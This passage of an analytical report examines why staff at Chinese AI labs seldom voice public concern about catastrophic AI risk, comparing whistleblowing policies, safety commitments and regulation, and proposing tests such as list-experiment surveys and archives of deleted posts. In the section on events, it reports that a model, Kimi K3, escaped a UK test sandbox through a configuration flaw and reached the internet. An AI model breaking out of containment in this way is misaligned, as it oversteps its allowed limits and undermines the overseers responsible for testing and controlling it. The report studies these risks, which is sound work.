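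Labs also help write the rules. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on generative AI security, which covers training data, models and safety assessments but not frontier risks. In the weeks after DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi, according to Singer and colleagues. This gave Liang a chance to raise any concerns he had about superintelligence directly with Xi. What he said is not public, and few of his engineers will ever get such a meeting.

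### What employees can tell their companies

Most people who worry about their work tell a colleague or a manager first. The Future of Life Institute looked for public whistleblowing policies at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba and found none. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), Zhipu chose "Prefer not to answer" when asked about its policy, and it skipped the questions again in 2026.

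The institute scored each company's reporting policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy covers broken safety promises. A comparison with the public dissenters counted earlier gives a strange result:

| Company | Reporting policy score | Known public dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 5 |
| Google | 5.6 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 11 to 14 |
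| Meta | 4.7 | None recorded by June 2026 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1 borderline case |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | None known |
| Mistral | 0.5 | None recorded by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None known |
| Zhipu | 0.0 | None known |

The three companies whose private channels score best have nearly all of the public dissenters. If private channels replaced public dissent, those companies should have the fewest.

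This doesn't mean that good reporting policies cause people to quit and denounce their employers. Public disputes and new laws have pushed American companies to write such policies, and both the policies and the dissent probably reflect how many worried people work at those companies. The institute gave zero points wherever it had no information, so DeepSeek could have an excellent policy that only its staff can see. But the scores make it harder to argue that Chinese labs are quiet because their staff can complain effectively in private.

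The only documented case of an employee using an internal route at one of the three Chinese companies is from Alibaba. Alibaba tells staff in its code of ethics to report violations to a compliance officer, and promises not to retaliate. In 2021, a woman who accused her manager and a client of sexual assault complained internally first. Alibaba ignored her and acted only after her post went viral. It dismissed ten other employees for publicising the affair, and eventually fired her too. The case didn't involve AI, but it gives Alibaba employees who remember it reason to doubt the company's promise.

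Safety concerns may now get more attention. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba, endorsed an industry alliance's AI Safety Commitments. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously and let outsiders oversee more of their work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that works with the alliance, then asked them for details of their safety teams by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI took this follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious, though CAICT has no power to enforce the promises.

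The results since then are mixed. Five of the ten companies that Concordia AI reviewed have published a recent safety evaluation. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, which is the closest thing to a public headcount for a Chinese lab's safety team. These staff work on immediate problems such as stopping users from tricking the model into breaking its rules. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's newsletter.

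A worried engineer at these companies can now talk to the safety team, but none of the companies has published a governance structure that would show whether that team can delay a release.

### The unkept promises from Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would identify and respond to severe risks. Three Chinese companies, including Zhipu, eventually signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

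None of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* after the 2025 Shanghai conference. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it still had no official framework. It said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI under control but hadn't published it because the field was changing fast and much was uncertain.

Labenz considered this a real failure. His best guess at the reason was that companies and officials in China see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping.

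That would explain why Zhipu hasn't published a framework, but not why it promised to. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published one together, and neither seems to have suffered for it, although a state-backed institute may have more freedom to do this than a private company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called leaving safety to the state "complete passivity".

Companies outside China have fallen short too. Mistral signed the Seoul AI safety commitments and hasn't published a framework either. Anthropic has published one, but in February 2026 it dropped its firm commitment to pause if the risks became too great.

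The missing frameworks matter for dissent because employees could cite them when raising concerns. Anthropic's reporting policy specifically covers violations of its published safety framework, so a researcher there can say that the company broke its own rule. A Zhipu researcher with the same worry would have to argue, without such a rule to cite, that the company is doing something dangerous.

### Procedure instead of public argument

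Huxiu attributes the absence of Chinese whistleblowers to China's handling of AI risk through administrative procedure. Its argument rests partly on who has the information. Li Yong, a former finance researcher whom Huxiu interviewed, said that in America the people who best understand the risks work for private companies. In this view, the American government can't watch what happens inside a lab, so it depends on whistleblowers, journalists, outside testers and courts to uncover what companies would rather hide, and people like Coxon do part of that work.

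According to Huxiu, the Chinese state decides how to balance development and safety, ministries divide each risk into duties for particular companies and products, and regulators enforce those duties through standards, filings and assessments. For example, new rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026. Huxiu presented them as turning the principle that people should stay in control of AI into practical requirements, such as reminding users that they are talking to a machine and preventing addiction.

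These are sensible rules for a companion app, but they would do nothing about a model that copied itself onto other computers. Li admitted that Chinese regulators concentrate on risks they can already identify. He thought extreme risks were further away for China because its models are behind. An engineer worried about those risks would therefore be raising the kind of problem that regulators have decided can wait.

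Huxiu also criticised the Chinese system, saying that it has plenty of rules but that it is hard to verify how well companies follow them, and that regulators don't know everything the companies know. This weakens Huxiu's own explanation, because if Chinese officials can't see inside the labs either, they need insiders to speak up just as much as American officials do.

Outside testing could help. CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT invited companies to submit models for tests that summer, with certificates and published results to follow. But participation is voluntary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* identified a deeper problem: Chinese bodies often have either the ability to test frontier models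 or authority over companies, but not both.

### Do lab employees use these routes?

The evidence for coexistence is strong. Yao, Zhou, Xue and Xi have all discussed the danger in public, and none of them works for a frontier company. Company employees who use the official routes are mostly founders and executives, such as Zhang Peng, who signed the superintelligence statement. Ordinary lab staff take part in only one of the routes, by writing some of the safety papers.

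Substitution is much harder to document. There is no well-known case of an engineer at a Chinese lab reporting a fear of catastrophe to a regulator instead of going public. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against substitution than it might seem, because a successful confidential report would not become public.

A few private reports could also make public silence much more likely. In the earlier hypothetical workforce of 3,000, with 20% of staff worried, about 4.2 people would dissent publicly at the Western rate. If five out of six of them went only to an official or a senior manager instead, the expected number of public dissenters would fall to 0.7, and the chance that nobody would dissent publicly would rise from 1.5% to about 50%. Three or four private conversations could account for that change, and outsiders would probably never hear about them.

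DeepSeek employees could plausibly be raising safety concerns privately. The Future of Life Institute notes a January 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. An employee who took that instruction seriously would have good reason to avoid going public, though it didn't stop Liu Shengyu from publishing his essay.

Private complaints can replace public dissent only if they work, or at least keep people satisfied. Some Western dissenters, such as Kokotajlo, complained privately first and went public when nothing changed. For private complaints to explain the Chinese silence, DeepSeek and the CAC would have to handle such concerns better than the Western labs do, or their staff would have to be more willing to give up after being ignored. In the second case, fear or a lack of alternatives keeps staff quiet, and the private route explains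 very little.

The official routes could also keep engineers quiet even if no engineer uses them. An engineer who trusts the government to keep AI safe, as the researchers Kevin Xu met did, has little reason to warn the public or the CAC, because he assumes the CAC already knows about the risks. Xu's conversations are direct evidence of this trust, while nobody has direct evidence of substitution. But the CAC learns about unreleased models mainly from the companies that build them, so if their engineers all assume it already knows about a problem, it may not find out until others have.

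## How to test the explanations against each other

An engineer who trusts the government to keep AI under control and an engineer who fears the government look the same from outside, because neither posts anything. To tell them apart, we need evidence that would differ depending on why people are quiet. The table lists what we would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | Chinese-educated staff at American labs | Lab staff in China after state media report the alarm | Differences between Chinese companies | Archives of deleted posts | Anonymous surveys |
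|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Less worry** | Speak up less, unless they start worrying once they work there | Little change | More concern where staff take AGI seriously | Almost nothing about catastrophic risk | Little worry, even in secret |
| **Political risk** | Speak up about as much as colleagues, except those with strong ties to China | More general warnings, but few about Chinese labs | More speech where political control is looser | Some warnings from lab staff | Much more worry in secret than in the open |
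| **Careers and workplaces** | Speak up about as much as colleagues | Little change | More speech where safety teams are larger | Few, because few people posted | Worry that people hide mainly from employers |
| **National development and rivalry** | Speak up less when a statement seems aimed at China | More attacks on American labs | Less speech where staff believe most in open models | Few | Worry, combined with opposition to slowing down |
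| **Other channels** | Speak up about as much as colleagues | More papers and private reports | Less public speech where staff can reach officials | Few | Worry, and reports of having told someone |

Many of the cells overlap, so one observation won't be enough to choose between the explanations. Equal outspokenness in America, for example, would fit three of the five rows. The tests below run from easiest to hardest.

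### People who changed setting

Many researchers at American labs went to the same universities as researchers at DeepSeek, but they have different employers and live under a different government. If they signed the July petition at the same rate as colleagues in the same jobs who studied elsewhere, a Chinese education would explain little of the silence, and something about working in China would have to explain the rest.

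Some certainly signed, including Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, who commented that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

Names allow a rough first count of the others. In the copied list of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories, about 33 of the 867 named people (3.8%) have both a Chinese surname and a given name in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in the Latin alphabet. About 125 (14%) have a surname of Chinese origin. The lower count misses people who studied in China but now use an English given name, and the higher count includes people whose families have lived in the United States for generations.

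Both numbers look low given how many people in American AI research were educated in China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study that found 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If the same were true of the named signatories, about 330 of them would be graduates of Chinese universities. The share is even higher in some teams. Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that seven of the first 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's Superintelligence Labs were born in China.

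But 38% is the wrong benchmark, because the study covered elite researchers and the petition's signatories include recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer. If 10% of everyone who might have signed had studied in China, we would expect 87 such names, which falls between the two counts. The 267 anonymous signatories add uncertainty, because people with relatives in China have an extra reason to withhold their names. If a third of the anonymous signatories had studied in China, the lower count would rise from 33 to 122, or 11% of all signatories.

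A better test would compare people who do the same work. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have used a suitable method. They started with 675 people who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019, and their dataset recorded where each person took a first degree and where each worked. Of the 675, 100 were researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions. Somebody could do the same for people named on recent technical papers from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and then check who signed. If 20% of the American-educated researchers signed and 10% of the Chinese-educated ones did, comparing about 200 people from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

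Unequal rates would be harder to interpret than equal ones. If Chinese-educated researchers signed less often, they might be less worried about safety or more worried about their visas. Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses their job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Huang and Woo, in *Tech Needs AI Talent From China and Other Countries*, found that anti-immigrant feeling and the standoff with China had unnerved some of these researchers. Others may worry about parents in China. Comparing recent arrivals with people who have lived in America for 15 years would help, because the second group is much more likely to have permanent residence, though their parents may still live in China.

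Some researchers may also distrust the people asking them to sign. Metz and Tan reported that Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic in 2025 (and is not the Yao Shunyu whom Tencent hired), wrote that he strongly disagreed with "the anti-China statements". He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with them too, but he saw no way to stay. He was therefore willing to criticise a powerful AI company in public, and he did so because of rivalry between the two countries. A researcher like him might fear losing control of AI and still refuse to sign something that Dario Amodei had signed.

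People who move to China would tell us even more, because we could compare the same person before and after the move. 凤凰网科技's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026) repeated a report that Wang Ruochen, who led the development of ChatGPT's voice mode, had left OpenAI and returned to China. According to an unconfirmed rumour, he was joining Tencent's Hunyuan team. Neither he nor Yin Xi, a physicist who announced on 3 November that he was leaving OpenAI, is known to have given safety as a reason for leaving.

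Suppose someone signed the petition in San Francisco, then joined Tencent and never mentioned the subject again. People rarely stop believing in a catastrophe because they change jobs, so the silence would suggest that the new setting caused it. It would not show whether Tencent or the government was responsible, and someone who chose to go back to China may have been less worried to begin with.

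Former employees of Chinese labs who now live abroad would be nearly as useful. They know what the labs are like and no longer depend on them for a salary. If several started talking about recklessness at their old companies, that would support political risk or career pressure as the explanation. If they had nothing to say even after years away, that would support low concern. No such person is known to have spoken out, but nobody has published a count of them. A Chinese non-compete can also last two years, which could keep recent leavers quiet.

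Finally, some Chinese companies have researchers overseas. ByteDance's Seed division recruits in Singapore and the United States as well as China. Its staff in the United States have the same employer as their colleagues in Beijing but much less reason to fear the Chinese police. If the US staff spoke out and the Beijing staff didn't, political risk would be the obvious explanation.

Employees of Chinese labs who work outside China have also been quiet so far. The copied petition has no signatories from ByteDance, although one of its engineers in California could have signed an appeal to the US government without it seeming odd. This is mild evidence that being in China only partly explains the silence. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how many of these employees work on frontier models and whether anyone asked them to sign.

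### Before and after events

If staff at Chinese labs have kept quiet because AI danger is a risky topic, they should have spoken more once officials and state media made it safer to discuss, which happened several times in 2026.

On 15 July *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article arguing that worries about AI were "by no means needless", in Sinocism's translation. In early August news broke that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment in Britain and reached the internet. The September resignations followed. The state-owned outlet Yicai covered three of them on 14 September and included Josh Engels's estimate that the chance of losing control of AI was above 20%.

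The state news agency Xinhua went further on 4 October, when *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (roughly "Departing employee says OpenAI lacks awareness of risk"; 王, 2026) summarised David Robinson's attack on OpenAI a day after it appeared in The Atlantic. The story also quoted Coxon's accusation without naming him.

In late November, China National Radio's website carried another Yicai story about fear inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the story, more than 20 insiders had described the labs' unreleased models, and many employees were no longer sure the public could safely have them. It also quoted the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who said many of the lab insiders he knew had gone from optimism to silence since June. He thought they were nervous about what they had seen. If he is right, silence at an American lab can also be a sign of fear.

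A Chinese engineer who wanted to warn about AI therefore had plenty of official material to quote, but no wave of warnings followed. The one prominent statement by a lab employee after Coxon's resignation was Liu Shengyu's essay, and he was worried about jobs and Anthropic's power. So fear of the topic probably explains less of the silence than it seemed to before July.

Fear of criticizing the wrong target could still explain much of the silence. The Xinhua and Yicai stories are about American labs. *Qiushi* did call for holding developers to account, but its writer was worried about people deferring to algorithms and becoming "data nodes", and did not discuss AI escaping from its makers. An engineer at Alibaba could have read all of these articles and still not known what would happen if he criticized Alibaba by name.

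The Kimi K3 incident is a better test because it involved a Chinese model. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) says the model exploited a configuration flaw and did no direct harm. Engineers at Moonshot who aren't worried about safety would probably blame the testers for the flaw. Frightened engineers with a private way to report concerns might write a report that we never see. Those without one might be the most careful about what they say. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down and "haul[ing] in those responsible". That would reassure many citizens, but it gives an engineer a strong reason not to publicize a near miss at his own company.

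September is a bad month for a before-and-after comparison because three relevant events happened within a week. Coxon resigned on the 8th, Amodei published his essay on the 12th, and China's new exit rules took effect on the 15th. Coxon's resignation could have encouraged Chinese staff to speak, while the essay and the exit rules could have discouraged them.

Chinese university researchers would be a useful comparison group, because they read the same news and had lived with travel controls for years but don't work for the labs. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of university researchers' public posts about AI that mentioned loss of control rose from 2% in the two months before Coxon resigned to 6% in the two months after, while the share for lab staff rose from 2% to 3%. Something about the labs would have held back the other three points. If both shares rose by four points,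 there would be no sign of an effect specific to the labs. If neither share changed, the most likely explanation would be that the resignations didn't impress either group.

The researcher would have to choose the accounts before looking at the posts. Otherwise they might pick the engineers who happened to say something interesting. Posts that disappeared before the count would also make lab staff look quieter than they were.

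### Comparing the seven companies

The seven companies differ in ways that should affect how freely people talk. China Chatbot found that models from Zhipu and Moonshot were more willing to answer questions on sensitive subjects such as China's human rights record, while those from Alibaba and DeepSeek kept closer to the Party's values. The writer guessed that company culture mattered more here than direct orders from the regulator. Meetings at Zhipu and Moonshot were also very informal.

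If political caution explains the silence, staff at Zhipu and Moonshot, where control is looser, should be the most outspoken about danger. The little evidence there is points the other way. Moonshot's technicians were outspoken, but they called safety research overrated. The essay that compared Anthropic to Hitler came from DeepSeek. Both observations count against the simple explanation that staff have hidden fears and would voice them under looser control, though each involves only a handful of people.

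Another test is to compare labs by ambition. Staff at a company that is seriously trying to build AGI should have more reason to think about what could go wrong. Thompson describes a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng showed his commitment to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and that other Chinese labs talk on earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement. If low ambition explains low concern, staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot should be the most worried.

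However, a founder's employees may not share his ambitions. China Chatbot took the view that researchers in Silicon Valley were as focused on AGI as their leaders, but that those at several Chinese labs cared mainly about the immediate problems of current models.

If careers are the main explanation, the first safety dissenters should come from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which can afford larger safety teams than a company of 300 people. If belief in open models keeps people quiet, ByteDance should be the exception among the seven, because it keeps most of its best models closed.

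None of these comparisons can use public dissent as the measure, because there has been none at any of the seven companies. A researcher would need a measure that varies between companies, such as the share of a company's papers that deal with loss of control, or the number of employees who discuss it under their own names.

Seven companies is also a very small sample. A researcher might find that the three companies with the loosest political control are also the three that talk most about catastrophic risk. There are 35 ways to choose three companies from seven, so this would happen by luck one time in 35. But if the researcher tried ten features, such as size, city, age and state investment, and the features were unrelated, the chance of at least one perfect match by luck would be 1 − (34/35)^10, or about 25%. Real companies' features are correlated, which makes it even harder to tell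 which one matters.

Following a single company over time would avoid some of this. China Chatbot reported that DeepSeek's models had become visibly more cautious since the leadership endorsed the company and government services adopted its models. If its staff also started posting less in early 2025, closer ties to the state would be a plausible cause. But DeepSeek became famous in the same weeks, which could also explain the drop, since famous companies everywhere tell their staff to be careful.

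### Looking for deleted posts

Finding a warning that a censor had removed would be more informative than any of these comparisons. It would show that at least one insider had been worried enough to speak, and that the silence was partly due to censorship.

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts developed the best-known method for finding deleted posts. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors often left up harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to act together. If the same pattern holds for AI, a lone engineer's warning should survive more often than a call for colleagues to sign something.

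A researcher studying deleted posts has to rely on copies that other people saved. China Digital Times, a site based in California, collects censored Chinese articles. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong built Weiboscope and WeChatscope to track posts that disappear from Weibo and WeChat. Individual readers also save pages. Zhang linked to an archived copy of Liu's essay even though the original was still online.

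Comparing two independent archives of deleted posts could give an estimate of how many posts both missed, using the method ecologists use to count fish. For example, if one archive holds 40 deleted posts by AI lab staff on any subject, the other holds 30, and 12 appear in both, then the second has caught 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all deleted posts, its 30 posts imply a total of about 100. The two archives hold 58 different posts between them, so about 42 would be missing from both.

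Both archives probably tend to save the same famous posts, which would make the estimate too low. Neither is likely to include posts from an engineer's WeChat account with 80 followers.

If the archives held many deleted complaints by lab staff about pay or politics but none about catastrophic risk, low concern would become a more likely explanation. Finding several deleted safety warnings would make political risk more likely. But a missing post doesn't show who removed it. The platform may have acted on official orders or out of caution, the employer may have complained, or the author may have regretted posting it. Staff who censor themselves never post in the first place, so an empty archive can't rule out fear.

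### Anonymous surveys

The most direct test would be to ask engineers at the labs. An ordinary anonymous survey might not work, because a worried engineer can't check that it is anonymous. A list experiment gives people some protection even if somebody reads their answers.

The researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, for example:

- I use an AI coding tool every day.
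- I would rather work on hardware than software.
- I expect to change jobs within two years.

The second group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "My company is doing too little to prevent its models from causing a catastrophe." Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 1.8, the difference of 0.2 means that about 20% of the second group agree with the sensitive statement. An answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether someone agrees with the sensitive statement, but an answer of "four" does, so the three harmless statements need to be chosen so that few people would agree with all of them.

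The researcher should also ask some people the sensitive question directly. If 3% admitted to being worried and the list experiment gave 20%, about 17% would be hiding their worry. If both methods gave 3%, few people would be hiding any. Comparing the two results is the clearest way to tell low concern from fear of speaking. The researcher could use extra lists to estimate how many people feared their employer or the authorities, and how many had already told a manager about their worries.

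In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) used four list experiments in a web survey in China to measure support for the government. Direct questions overstated support in all four, by 16 to 22 percentage points. The overstatement was largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Staff at AI labs are mostly young, urban and well paid, so researchers should expect them to self-censor too.

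Other list experiments in China have given very different results. *Making the list reevaluating political trust and social desirability in China* contrasts a face-to-face national survey, which found only 4 points of hidden distrust in the central government, with two online studies that found 28 and 25. The 25-point estimate comes from the later, published version of Robinson and Tannenberg's study. Since the method has given results from 4 to 28 points on similar questions, a single survey of lab staff shouldn't convince anyone. None of these studies asked about AI, and people who hide their opinion of the government may still be frank about superintelligence.

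The protection also makes the answers much less precise, because most of the variation comes from the harmless statements. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the answers, d is the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a standard deviation of 1:

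| Share who agree | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 390 |
| 10% | About 1,570 |
| 5% | About 6,270 |

The experiment would need more than 12,500 people to detect a worried minority of 5%, over four times the hypothetical workforce of 3,000 used earlier. Even if all 3,000 replied, it could reliably detect only a share of about 10% or more. Telling 20% apart from 5% would take around 700 people per group. This comparison matters most because, at the Western rate of speaking out, silence would be surprising if 20% of staff were worried but not if 5% were.

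Getting 1,400 employees of Chinese labs to answer would be extremely hard. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had fewer than 1,000 employees in 2025. The companies are unlikely to help with a survey that might embarrass them, and foreign organisations can't legally run one in China without a licensed local agency. A researcher could instead hand out anonymous paper forms at conferences abroad, such as NeurIPS. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, according to KrASIA, and a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of its top papers. But officials now decide whether some lab employees may travel, and those they allow to go may be the ones least likely to cause trouble.

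If a survey found little worry, we still wouldn't know whether staff had considered the danger and dismissed it or had never thought much about it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) suggest a way to find out. They gave people in China free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead them to read politically sensitive news, but temporary encouragement did, and they kept reading after it ended. Their beliefs and intentions also changed substantially. Many lab researchers already read X, so they have access. One could invite half of a group of AI students to a paid seminar on loss of control, then compare how worried the two halves are a year later.

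The strongest objection to all of this is the possible harm to respondents. A list experiment hides a respondent's opinion, but not the fact that he answered a foreigner's questions about his employer's safety. At a company of only a few hundred people, his age, job title and year of joining could identify him. He might lose his job or his permission to travel. The Manus case shows how much pressure a travel ban can apply. After the authorities stopped the company's two founders from leaving China, they considered raising about $1 billion to buy it back from Meta, according to *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (2026).

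A responsible survey would therefore collect no job titles, ask about opinions but not about particular models, and publish nothing on any single company. That would make it impossible to compare DeepSeek with Alibaba. Surveying only people who have left Chinese labs and settled abroad would be safer, but they may be more worried about AI risk, or less afraid to speak out, than the colleagues who stayed.
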